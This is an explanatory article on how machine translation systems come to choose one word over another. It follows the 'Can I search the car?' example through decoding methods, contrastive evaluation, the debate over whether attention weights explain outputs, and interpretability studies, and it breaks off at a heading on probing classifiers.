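# Where a machine translation system chooses a word, and why the choice is hard to locate

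## What it means for a translation system to choose a word

The English question "Can I search the car?" has two straightforward Spanish translations that use different verbs. "¿Puedo registrar el auto?" asks permission to inspect the car, while "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" asks permission to go and look for it. Machine translation, which is translation by software, has to produce one verb or the other. When a police officer asks a driver this question through a translation app, as happened in a case that later went to court, whoever is accountable for a wrong verb needs to know what produced it. An engineer who wants to prevent the next such error needs to know exactly which part of the system to change.

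A translation system chooses "buscar" when it outputs "buscar" where it could have output "registrar"; this implies no deliberation. The word or phrase it outputs for a source word is that word's rendering. English "search" covers the senses of both Spanish verbs, so only the surrounding words can show which is meant. Neural networks, the kind of software behind nearly all current machine translation, had trouble with such words early on. In *Handling Homographs in Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Lu and Neubig (2017) translated English test sets into German, French and Chinese and checked each word's rendering against a human translation. In all three languages, accuracy fell as the number of dictionary senses of the English word rose. In one sentence, criminal "charges" against four men were translated into Chinese with a word for fees. In another, the "room" a couch takes up was translated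 into French as "chambre", a bedroom.

Systems have improved a great deal since. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, judged the best English-to-Spanish systems close to flawless, and no other language pair that year was easier. But a system with a high average score can still choose the wrong verb in a five-word question with almost no context.

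### What the model is made of

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose constants, called parameters, are set by training on examples. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Registrar" might be one token in one model and two in another; the example here treats it as one. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers (500 of them in Liu and colleagues' system), and each layer then changes that vector. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. By the middle of the network, the hidden state at "search" may carry information about the rest of the sentence as well as the word itself.

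The classic translation network has two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into hidden states. The decoder writes the translation one token at a time, and at each step it draws on the tokens it has already written and on the encoder's hidden states. An attention mechanism connects the halves. For each step $t$ it compares the decoder's state with every source position $k$, converts the comparisons into positive weights $\alpha_{t,k}$ that sum to one, and passes on the weighted mixture of the encoder's hidden states $h_k$:

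$$a_t = \sum_{k} \alpha_{t,k}\, h_k$$

If the weight on "search" is 0.7, seven tenths of the mixture comes from that position. For some years, many researchers took such weights as an explanation of the output.

Liu and colleagues used recurrent networks, which carry a running state from word to word, with one attention mechanism between the two halves. The Transformer, which displaced recurrent networks, has several attention mechanisms side by side in every layer. Each one is called an attention head and has its own weights over the other positions. A typical Transformer encoder has 48 heads, according to Voita's *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, a survey of her experiments on translation models. Feed-forward layers between the attention steps process each position separately. These layers consist of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the hidden state, and that number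 determines how much of a fixed vector it adds to that state.

In a Transformer, each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to the hidden state, which is a running sum, rather than replacing it. Dozens of components can therefore each push the sum slightly towards "buscar" while others push it towards "registrar", and the network has no separate place where it adds up their contributions.

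Many current systems don't have a separate encoder and decoder. A decoder-only language model, the type behind ChatGPT and Gemini, receives the instruction to translate, the English sentence and the Spanish written so far as one continuous sequence, and predicts the next token. The same heads and feed-forward layers process the English and produce the Spanish. An encoder's hidden state at "search" can include information from "car", two words later, because each position can draw on the words before and after it. In a decoder-only model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "search" cannot include information from "car". That information can affect the Spanish verb only through processing at "car" itself or while the model writes the translation.

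The best public evidence of how much of today's translation such models do comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which compares systems every year on fresh texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that generative language models were the predominant approach among 36 teams, and that Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 language pairs. Six outside teams still reported using an encoder-decoder.

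The 2026 results support the same conclusion. For *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) entered translations picked from the output of seven models. Human annotators rated the entry level with the strongest systems where the selection procedure had kept a candidate from a frontier language model, and up to 17 points lower on a 100-point scale where it had not. The automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also places general-purpose systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top, but it deserves less weight because it places human translation from scratch in the middle.

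*Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reports that language models scored well above an ordinary translation service on the WMT26 test texts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.6 out of 100 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 89.5, compared with 66.5 for Microsoft Translator. Language models did the grading, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the two graders, so its own score is suspect. A separate grader gave DeepSeek 83.5 and Microsoft 67.0, so most of the gap remains.

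### From scores to a word

Both kinds of network end in the same way. After the last layer, the model holds one hidden state $h$ for the position where the next token will go. (In a decoder-only model that has written "¿Puedo", this is the hidden state at "Puedo".) Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector $w_v$ of its own, and the model multiplies the two to obtain a raw score, the logit $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. A function called softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities:

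$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which has 50,000 words in the system of Liu and colleagues. The sum is the same for every candidate, so the ratio between two candidates' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits. Researchers call this gap the logit difference and usually use it to measure a choice between two words.

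The probability of a whole translation $y$ of a source sentence $x$ follows by multiplication. Each token has a probability given the source and the tokens before it, and the model's probability for the sentence is the product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for everything written before step $t$.

The numbers in this car example are invented. Suppose a model has written "¿Puedo" and gives "buscar" a probability of 0.55 and "registrar" 0.35, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The logit difference is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.35, about 0.45 in favour of "buscar". Suppose also that "el auto", treated as a single step for brevity, follows "buscar" with probability 0.60 and "registrar" with probability 0.97. "Buscar" has other plausible continuations, such as "en el auto" (in the car), whereas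 "registrar" is normally followed directly by its object.

| Verb | Probability after "¿Puedo" | Probability of "el auto" next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| buscar | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.330 |
| registrar | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.340 |

Both sentences begin with "¿Puedo", and the closing question mark is nearly certain in both, so the products are enough to compare them.

Greedy search takes the most likely token at each step, so it outputs "buscar" without evaluating any continuation of "registrar". Beam search extends several unfinished translations in parallel. With a beam of two (Liu and colleagues used five), it keeps both verbs at the step where they appear, then compares 0.330 for "buscar" with 0.340 for "registrar" and outputs "registrar". The parameters and probabilities are the same in both cases, so the search procedure alone determines whether the driver hears a request to inspect the car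 or to go and find it.

The margin is also thin. If the probability of "el auto" after "registrar" fell from 0.97 to 0.94, the product for "registrar" would drop to 0.329 and beam search would return "buscar" instead, even though nothing would have changed at the verb's position or before it.

Greedy search looks for the most probable next token, while beam search looks (approximately) for the most probable complete sentence, so neither answer is the model's "real" preference. "Buscar" has more probability in total, but the model divides it among more sentences. Many language-model services instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, so this model would write "buscar" in about 55 runs out of 100 and "registrar" in about 35. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Kocmi and colleagues set it to zero when they collected translations from language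 models for the 2025 round, which in effect selects the most probable token every time.

Some systems move the choice out of the token-by-token process. At WMT25, eleven teams used minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which the system generates many translations and keeps the one that agrees most with the others. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two language models each translated every document eight times. After the first attempt, each model was given the previous translation and asked to improve it. A language model then compared the candidates in pairs, in both orders to offset its bias towards one position. This took 142 comparisons for one document, and the candidate with the best win-loss record became the output.

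If some of the eight candidates had "buscar" and others "registrar", the comparisons would pick the verb by picking a whole text. This is an imprecise way to choose a verb. In a trial on eight human-scored translations per text, the comparing model that Wu and colleagues adopted ranked the annotators' favourite first in 20 per cent of cases for Chinese and 36 per cent for Russian, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance.

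A selection step can introduce an error that the translating models had avoided. Kanojia and colleagues at first used automatic quality scores to select one candidate per document from a pool of up to 26. An audit flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms over Indonesian. Of 198 documents meant for Kazakh, 51 had come out in Russian. The same pools contained candidates in the right language with only slightly worse scores, and penalizing the wrong language during selection brought the count to zero without any change to a translating model. An investigator who examined the network that produced one of the Russian texts could have learned why it wrote Russian, but not why that text was selected.

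### When an earlier word settles a later one

Each token becomes part of the input for the next, which makes it hard to say at which word the system made a choice. In Spanish, the "bank" in "We walked to the bank" is "el banco" if it holds money and "la orilla" if it is the edge of a river. Once the decoder has written "Caminamos hasta la", the noun "banco" would break gender agreement, and a competent model gives nearly all its probability to "orilla" or another feminine noun. Someone who examines only the noun's position will find an easy prediction there. The model chose between the two translations one step earlier, at the article, even though the English "the" has no gender and no second meaning.

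Agreement of this kind is usual but not guaranteed. Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems still made errors in gender choice and agreement in some language pairs in 2025.

Measurements on encoder-decoder models fit the general picture. Voita estimated how much of each prediction came from the source sentence and how much from the target words already written. The source accounts for all of the first prediction, because no target words have been written yet, and its share declines as the translation grows. She then gave the model the beginning of an unrelated target sentence. The source's share fell sharply at all later positions, even when the false beginning was a single token long. So one word can redirect much of what comes after it. But these results are averages over many sentences from one family of models, and they don't show the relative influence of "Puedo" and "search"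 on a particular output.

### Three questions under one phrase

"Where is the decision?" runs together three questions that call for different experiments.

One question is about *selection*, meaning at which step and by what procedure the token became part of the output. Greedy search adds "buscar" at the verb's position and keeps it. With a beam of two, the system doesn't settle on a verb until it has scored "el auto". In the pipeline of Wu and colleagues, it doesn't settle on one until the last comparison between finished documents. We can answer this question from a complete log of candidates and scores, without looking inside the network.

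The question of *settling* is from which layer onward, within a single step, the outcome is fixed. A researcher can take the hidden state at "Puedo" after each layer, apply the final scoring to it early, and compare the scores of the two verbs. In a model of 40 layers, again with invented numbers, neither verb might score well up to layer 20, "registrar" might lead from layer 24, and "buscar" might overtake it at layer 31 and stay ahead. The outcome then settles at layer 31, because that is when the lasting lead first shows up in the final scoring. Information that favours "buscar" may have been present much earlier in a form that the final scoring could not yet pick up.

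*Cause* concerns which components would have changed the outcome if they had behaved differently. To find them, a researcher has to intervene in the model's computation. Ablation switches a component off or replaces its output with an average. Activation patching copies a component's output from one run, say on "Can I inspect the car?", into another. Suppose that switching off one attention head in layer 9 moves the logit difference from 0.45 in favour of "buscar" to 0.20 in favour of "registrar". The head therefore affected the choice, which settled 22 layers later. This test does not rule out that other components affected it too.

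So "layer 9", "layer 31" and "after 'el auto'" can all be correct answers about the same sentence, but they may not explain the same word. In the worked example, "buscar" scores highest at the verb's position, and a careful study of layers and heads at that position would explain why. If the system uses beam search, however, it outputs "registrar", so the study would explain a word that isn't in the translation.

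### Contrastive evaluation

Many experiments on ambiguous words avoid the search procedure by having the model score supplied translations instead of producing its own. In a contrastive evaluation, the researcher supplies two translations that differ in one word, one of them correct, and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. The model processes each translation token by token, as if it had written the text itself, and the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. For the running example, with inspection as the intended meaning, the pair would be "¿Puedo registrar el auto?" and "¿Puedo buscar el auto?".

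Contrastive pairs are attractive because the researcher controls which words are compared. In free translation, the system may produce a third verb or rearrange the sentence, and someone then has to work out which target word corresponds to "search" before marking it right or wrong. Liu and colleagues needed an automatic word aligner for that step, and the aligner made errors of its own. Contrastive pairs need no aligner, and the results from thousands of them can be reported as a simple percentage. The method does require access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with translation services that return only text.

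The test also measures something other than the translation users get. With the invented numbers, the model passes, 0.340 against 0.330, but a greedy system built on it still prints "buscar". A pass also doesn't show that the model favours the right verb at the verb's position. There, "registrar" gets 0.35 against 0.55 for "buscar", and the correct sentence scores higher only because of the two words that follow. A researcher who wants to know about the verb has to report its logit difference alongside the sentence score.

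## Up to 2021: phrase tables, then attention weights, read as the record of a choice

Phrase-based statistical systems, the leading kind of machine translation from the early 2000s until about 2015, assembled translations from stored phrase pairs and ranked them by a handful of named, weighted scores. An engineer could therefore see which phrase pairs and scores had led a system to output "buscar". Neural systems have no such list of scores. From 2014 until about 2021, many researchers used attention weights as a substitute, while others tested whether the weights really explained the system's choices.

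### A score with named parts

The stored pairs sit in a phrase table. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, built theirs from European Parliament debates and their translations. A program called GIZA++ first estimated which word in one language corresponds to which word in the other. A set of such links is a word alignment. Koehn and colleagues then collected every pair of phrases whose words link only to each other. A phrase here is any run of consecutive words, so even "house the" can be one. The probability of a source phrase $\bar{x}$ given a target phrase $\bar{y}$ is a relative frequency:

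$$\phi(\bar{x} \mid \bar{y}) = \frac{\text{count}(\bar{x}, \bar{y})}{\sum_{\bar{x}'} \text{count}(\bar{x}', \bar{y})}$$

The phrase table gives the probability of the source phrase given the target phrase. This looks backwards, but it follows from Bayes' rule, under which the system multiplies that probability by the probability of the target sentence. In translation from English into Spanish, if 60 of every 100 occurrences of "buscar" in the training text link to "search", the table entry for that pair is 0.6. "Registrar" also translates "register" and "record", so a smaller share of its occurrences links to "search" and its entry is lower.

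A language model supplies the probability of the target sentence. In 2003 such models were built from counts of short word sequences in target-language text. Koehn and colleagues used one that predicted each word from the two before it, and they added one score for changes in word order and another for length.

The general form comes from Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*. The system outputs the translation with the highest weighted sum of features:

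$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{m} \lambda_m\, h_m(y, x)$$

Each feature $h_m$ is usually the logarithm of a probability, and each $\lambda_m$ is its weight. When all the weights equal one, the ranking is the same as ranking by the product of the probabilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two Spanish translations of "Can I search the car?" differ only in the features below.

| | buscar | registrar |
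|---|---|---|
| Phrase-table probability | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Language-model probability | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Score with language-model weight 1.5 | 0.0017 | 0.0022 |

In logarithms, the phrase table contributes 1.10 in favour of "buscar" and the language model 0.92 in favour of "registrar", so "buscar" wins by 0.18. If the language model's weight is raised to 1.5, its contribution grows to 1.37 and "registrar" wins by 0.28. The choice changes when the weight passes 1.2.

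An automatic procedure sets these weights. Och and Ney fitted theirs on 276 sentences from German-English dialogues about appointments and travel. The language model's weight fell to 0.86 and the phrase component's rose to 2.33, with the four weights scaled to average one. The share of test sentences for which the system's output did not exactly match any human translation dropped from 86.9 to 81.7 per cent, although the phrase pairs and the language model had not changed.

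### What the trace explains, and what it leaves out

Stahlberg (2019), in the survey *Neural Machine Translation*, notes that a phrase-based system produces a word alignment along with its translation, and that this alignment can serve as an explanation. Each target phrase comes from exactly one source phrase. For the car sentence, a log would contain the entry that linked "search" to "buscar", both probabilities and both weights. To find what caused the choice, an engineer could change any of these numbers and recompute the winner. She could also trace the 0.6 back to the sentence pairs it was counted from.

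The answer gives the numbers but doesn't explain why "buscar" and "search" appeared together so often in the training text, except that the collection happened to contain those sentences. The links behind the counts are also estimates, made by GIZA++. A weight of 1.5 would be the value that worked best on average over a few hundred development sentences, and none of those sentences has to involve a car or a search.

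No entry in the phrase table represents the sense of "search" either. Context can affect the verb only through a longer phrase pair, such as one for "search the car", or through the neighbouring Spanish words in the language model. Koehn and colleagues found that phrases of up to three words gave top performance, so longer phrases added little. A remark by the officer two sentences earlier could not have changed the verb.

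The trace also shows only one route to the output. The system can reach the same Spanish sentence by dividing the English into phrases in several ways, and in principle the sentence's probability is the sum over all of them. Och and Ney describe the usual shortcut, which scores a translation by its best alignment alone. The search also discards low-scoring partial translations early, so a log of the final candidates may not contain "registrar".

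Errors in phrase-based systems were often easy to see. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) gave a phrase-based and a neural system a German clause in which police "einkesselte" (closed in on) a man. The verb had not occurred in the training data. The phrase-based system copied it into the English. The neural system wrote that police "stabbed" him, which is fluent but false, and there was no table entry to trace "stabbed" back to.

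### Why attention looked like an alignment

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to solve another problem. Earlier encoder-decoders compressed the whole source sentence into one vector and did badly on long sentences. Attention gave the decoder a new mixture of the encoder's hidden states $h_k$ at every step, with weights that come from a score for each source position $k$:

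$$e_{t,k} = a(s_{t-1}, h_k), \qquad \alpha_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(e_{t,k})}{\sum_{j} \exp(e_{t,j})}$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the decoder's hidden state just before it generates token $t$, and $a$ is a small feed-forward network trained jointly with the rest of the model.

Bahdanau and colleagues called $a$ an alignment model and described $\alpha_{t,k}$ as the probability that target word $t$ "is aligned to, or translated from" source word $k$. Their plots for English-French sentences looked like convincing alignments. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight at "zone" fell on "Area", and the weights at the next two French words fell on "Economic" and then "European". Anyone could print such a plot for any sentence, and it resembled the links in a phrase-based log.

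In one of their examples, the model translates "the man" as "l'homme". To choose the article, it has to know which noun follows, because "the" can become "le", "la", "les" or "l'". The plot showed weight on both "the" and "man" while the model wrote the article, whereas a translator would link the article to "the" alone. Bahdanau and colleagues reasonably counted the extra weight as an advantage, but it means that the weights mix the word being translated with other words that help determine the form of its translation.

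An attention weight also applies to a position, not a word. The encoder's hidden state at "search" can include information from "car", so weight on that position may pass on information from both words.

The formula also limits how well attention weights can explain why one verb beat another. The weights depend on $s_{t-1}$, so the model computes them before it scores any candidate for step $t$, and "buscar" and "registrar" get their logits from the same mixture. The difference between those logits arises from what the mixture contains and what the later parts of the network do with it, so an attention plot can at most show where the information came from.

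### Measuring the resemblance

To test the resemblance, researchers borrowed a measure from statistical translation. Och and Ney (2003), in *Comparison of Statistical Alignment Models*, asked annotators to mark unambiguous links as sure ($S$) and debatable ones as possible ($P$), with every sure link also counting as possible. For a set $A$ of proposed links, the alignment error rate is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

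In an invented annotation of "¿Puedo registrar el auto?", the sure links are Can–Puedo, search–registrar, the–el and car–auto. I–Puedo is only possible, because the Spanish verb form implies the pronoun. To turn attention into links, researchers usually take the source word with the most weight at each target word. If this gives I–Puedo, car–registrar, the–el and car–auto, two of the four links are sure and three, including those two, are possible, so the error rate is $1 - 5/8$, or 37.5 per cent.

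Suppose the system had instead written "buscar" and put most of its attention weight on "search" at that step, with the other links unchanged. Annotators would link "search" to "buscar" just as firmly, and the error rate would be 12.5 per cent. The sentence with the wrong verb would get the better alignment score. Alignment concerns which source word a translation belongs to, and both verbs belong to "search".

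Alignment error rate was a poor predictor of translation quality even for phrase-based systems. Fraser and Marcu (2007), in *Measuring Word Alignment Quality for Statistical Machine Translation*, built phrase-based French-English systems that differed only in their word alignments. They compared the error rates with BLEU, an automatic score for how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and found that alignment quality explained 16 per cent of the variation in BLEU. Part of the problem was the formula, which doesn't penalise an imbalance between finding the sure links and avoiding false ones, so a program could improve its score by proposing very few links. Fraser and Marcu recommended dropping the measure, but studies of attention kept using it. These studies take one source word per target word, so they can't improve their scores by proposing few links. Their scores are only roughly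 comparable with those of GIZA++, which may propose more or fewer links.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, made that comparison on 508 German-English sentence pairs with manual alignments. They trained two recurrent networks on 4.2 million sentence pairs. In the simpler one, each attention step ignored the previous ones, and the alignment error rate was 60 per cent. The other fed the result of each attention step into the next, and its error rate was 37 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for GIZA++. The network with the better alignments also translated better, which might suggest that the purpose of attention is alignment.

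### Doubts from single-layer attention

In *Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model*, Cohn, Hoang and colleagues (2016) had already reported that attention failed to capture many well-known properties of word-based translation models, and they proposed ways to build those properties in.

Koehn and Knowles then found a case in which attention weights could not be read as word alignments. They aligned the input and output of six neural systems with fast-align, another statistical alignment program, and counted how often the source word with the most attention was the one fast-align had chosen. The two agreed on 72.5 to 78.0 per cent of words for five translation directions, but on only 14.9 per cent for German to English. In the example they printed, every link was off by one position, yet the translations were good, and Koehn and Knowles knew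 of no intuitive explanation.

One possible explanation for the mismatch is that hidden states overlap. If the state next to a word also contains what the decoder needs from that word, the model can learn to attend to that state instead without any loss. The language pair alone can't explain the mismatch, because Ghader and Monz's better system also translated German into English and stayed fairly close to human alignments. Anyone who trusted the plot from Koehn and Knowles's system would have attributed nearly every word of a good translation to the wrong source word.

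Ghader and Monz also reported results for verbs, which matters for "search". Averaged over all words, 54 per cent of the attention fell on the aligned source word, compared with 68 per cent for nouns and 49 per cent for verbs. The model still predicted verbs better than nouns on average, and for verbs the distance between attention and alignment was only weakly related to the quality of the prediction. When the model wrote a verb, 16 per cent of the attention that fell outside the aligned word went to adverbs and negation, and 9 per cent each went to auxiliaries, subjects and objects.

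Ghader and Monz took this as evidence that the stray attention is useful, because a verb's translation depends on its subject and object. In "Can I search the car?", for example, the object could affect how "search" is translated. If the stray attention is useful, that would also explain why training attention on GIZA++ alignments had brought large gains for product listings full of rare names but small gains elsewhere. But the share Ghader and Monz measured was small, at 9 per cent of the stray attention or about 5 per cent of the total, and punctuation received more. They also didn't alter any weights, so they could not show that the attention on objects changed the translation of any verb.

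### Attention to ambiguous words

If attention brings in the context that settles a word's sense, a model should spread its attention weights more widely when it translates an ambiguous word. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018) set out to confirm this in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*. They trained a recurrent network and a Transformer on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs, then tested them on 6,330 sentences containing ambiguous German nouns such as "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. The sentences came from a contrastive test set, but Tang and colleagues had the models produce their own translations and checked the English noun in each.

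Contrary to their hypothesis, neither model moved attention weight from the ambiguous noun to its context. In the Transformer, the average weight on an ambiguous noun during its own translation was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for all nouns and 0.57 for all words. In the recurrent network, it was 0.63 for ambiguous nouns and 0.62 for all nouns. Translations were right more often when the ambiguous noun received more weight.

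Tang and colleagues concluded that the encoder has probably already used context to settle a word's sense, and that attention between encoder and decoder is not the main way context does this. In the car question, the hidden state at "search" would then already contain enough information about "car" to distinguish inspecting from looking for something, and the decoder would only have to read it. The German noun "Stelle", which can mean a job or a place, fits this account. In one sentence, the words for "guarantee" and "people" indicated that it meant a job, and the recurrent network translated it as "job" with only a little attention weight on "people".

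Tang and colleagues' inference is plausible but indirect, because they measured attention weights, not the contents of the hidden states. The Transformer figure also depends on how they combined the eight attention heads in each layer. They kept the largest weight from any head before averaging over layers, so one head focused on the noun is enough to produce a high value, even if another puts most of its weight on the context. The weight on the noun also varied by layer, rising up to the fifth of eight layers and then falling. In the eighth layer, the words for "guarantee" and "people" received clear weight while the model wrote "job". The Transformer's decoder may therefore still have drawn some context directly from the source.

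In the same study, contrastive evaluation overstated how often the models translated the noun correctly. When scoring supplied translations, the recurrent network picked the correct one in 84.0 per cent of cases and the Transformer in 90.3 per cent. In their own translations, the noun was right in 80.2 and 85.5 per cent of cases respectively, after a manual correction for words that the automatic check had missed. Errors occurred despite high attention on the noun, and more than four fifths of them in each model involved senses that appeared fewer than 2,000 times in the training data.

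### Which layer, and which head?

A Transformer has a separate set of attention weights for each head in each layer. In *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) added up the weights of all heads in each decoder layer of a six-layer Transformer and measured each layer's alignment error rate. They compared the results with fast-align and a crude baseline that links words by how often they occur together in the training data.

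| Alignment error rate, per cent | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 73.3 | 88.4 |
| Layer 2 | 52.7 | 72.1 |
| Layer 3 | 45.2 | 56.7 |
| Layer 4 | 51.2 | 54.0 |
| Layer 5 | 86.9 | 82.4 |
| Layer 6 | 92.1 | 94.0 |
| Co-occurrence baseline | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| fast-align | 36.6 | 26.6 |

The last layer's attention weights had almost nothing to do with word alignment. For German, no layer beat the co-occurrence baseline. An investigator would explain the same translation differently depending on whether they looked at the weights of layer 3 or layer 6, and nothing in the network would show which layer to believe.

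Li and colleagues got better alignments by changing the input. They replaced the vector of one source word with zeros and recorded how far the probability of a target word fell:

$$R(y_t, x_k) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{k \to 0})$$

On human translations that the researchers supplied, this method had an error rate of 41.8 per cent for Chinese, against 45.2 for the best attention layer and 56.4 for the average over layers. On 200 of the model's own translations, aligned by hand, its error rate was 20.4 per cent, against 25.2 for fast-align.

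Unlike an attention weight, $R$ is calculated separately for each candidate word. In an invented example, replacing "car" with zeros might lower the probability of "registrar" from 0.35 to 0.15 and raise that of "buscar" from 0.55 to 0.70. The relevance of "car" is then 0.20 for "registrar" and −0.15 for "buscar", which gives some information about the choice between them.

The same subtraction works for target words already written. Using it, Li and colleagues found that about three in ten target words depended more on earlier target words than on the source. One was "He" in the name of the navigator Zheng He. Its Chinese character usually means "and", and a phrase-based system translated it that way. The Transformer correctly wrote "He", and the measurements linked that word to the English "Zheng" just before it as well as to the Chinese character. A plot of the weights between encoder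 and decoder would have left out "Zheng", because those weights cover only source positions.

### Changing the weights

While all these comparisons only observe the weights, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) changed them in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a recurrent German-English network with a single attention mechanism. At each translation step, they replaced the weights with others in which the source word that had received the most weight no longer stood out, and checked whether the model still ranked the same token first. They altered one step at a time so that no change could carry over to later words.

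In one sentence, the model produced "accessible" with most of its attention weight on "verfügbar", the German word for it. When Moradi and colleagues gave that word no weight and put most of it on "alle" ("everyone"), the model still produced "accessible". They tried three replacements on the whole test set: shuffling the weights randomly, weighting all source words equally, and removing the largest weight. They also tested some milder and harsher changes for comparison. The table gives the share of tokens that stayed the same. Function words include "the" and "of", and content words carry most of the meaning.

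| Change to the weights | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Only the largest weight kept | 71% | 83% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |

Moradi and colleagues concluded that attention can't reliably explain a model's decisions, reasoning that two contradictory explanations of one decision can't both be right. The case is strong for function words and for the marker that ends a sentence, which the model still produced in 94 per cent of cases with altered attention weights. An engineer who wants to know why a translation broke off early will therefore learn little from the weights at that point.

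For a verb such as "registrar", the table supports the more moderate conclusion that the source position with the most weight usually did matter. In 79 per cent of cases none of the three replacements preserved a content word, whereas keeping only the largest weight preserved 83 per cent. Moradi and colleagues point out that their percentages are lower bounds, because they tried only a few of the possible replacements. But a token that stays the same when the weights change doesn't prove that the original weights had no effect. Neighbouring positions may still supply information about the same word after the largest weight is removed. Common content words are also often predictable from the English alone. For example, "bit" was preserved in 88 per cent of cases, presumably because it so often follows "a little".

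### A dispute about explanation

Moradi and colleagues took the random shuffle from Jain and Wallace's *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), which had started a wider argument. Jain and Wallace worked mainly with text classifiers and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which input words mattered, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Moradi and colleagues cautioned that such results don't transfer easily to translation, where the model selects from a whole vocabulary at every step rather than from a few labels.

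Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had invented new weights for each example while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that no trained model would produce tell us little about the ones it did produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. They also gave the weights to a simpler classifier, and the original weights were more useful to it than the imitations. On some datasets, though, equal weights worked as well as learned ones, so attention could not explain the predictions there.

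The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". An account is plausible if a person finds it reasonable, and faithful if it describes what the model computed. A second plausible account counts against faithfulness only if the model could have produced the same output in just one way. Someone who must answer for "buscar" needs a faithful account. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to Moradi and colleagues, who swapped the weights inside a fixed model too. It weakens the inference from their figures of 68 and 21 per cent, but it doesn't show that the weights are a faithful account.

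### Weights multiplied by vectors

Part of the trouble is that the weight is only one factor in a product. A Transformer head transforms each hidden state $h_k$ into another vector, $f(h_k)$, then adds up the terms $\alpha_{t,k} f(h_k)$. If $f(h_k)$ is close to zero, even a large weight adds very little. Kobayashi and colleagues, in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020), therefore measured the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{t,k} f(h_k) \rVert$.

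Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head gives the question mark a weight of 0.6 and "search" a weight of 0.3, and that their transformed vectors have lengths 0.2 and 1.5. The question mark then contributes 0.12 and "search" contributes 0.45, so "search" contributes more despite its lower weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that large weights on uninformative tokens often went with short vectors, and that the lengths gave reasonable word alignments in a Transformer translation model where the raw weights did not. Ding and colleagues had already used gradients to get better alignments than attention gave. But the length of a term doesn't reveal its direction, so a long vector from "search" could raise the logit of "buscar", that of "registrar", or both equally.

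In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences but Largely Explain Model Predictions*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) explained the large weights on uninformative tokens. They found that the weights were systematically wrong as alignments because much of the attention went to source tokens with little content, such as the end-of-sentence marker. This happened when the model relied on the words it had already written. Placing weight on these tokens reduces the contribution of the source, so a large weight on one of them was a usable sign that the next word came mostly from the target side. In the car sentence, a large weight on the final question mark while the model writes "auto" could mean that "registrar el" has already made the noun likely.

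After that result, attention weights could again be used as evidence of the balance between source and target, at least in the models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested. They still lacked the detail of a phrase-based system's log, which matched each rendering to one source phrase and one row of numbers. Decoder-only models have no encoder-decoder weights to read this way, although researchers have since found individual heads in them that align source and target tokens.

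## 2017 to 2021: looking for the chosen sense in layers, neurons and attention heads

Attention weights can at most show where a model's information came from. To learn what the information was, researchers began to examine the hidden states. If an encoder separates the two senses of "search", its hidden states at that word should differ consistently between sentences about inspecting a car and sentences about looking for one. Some researchers trained classifiers to detect such differences. Others switched off or altered single neurons and attention heads.

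### How a probe works

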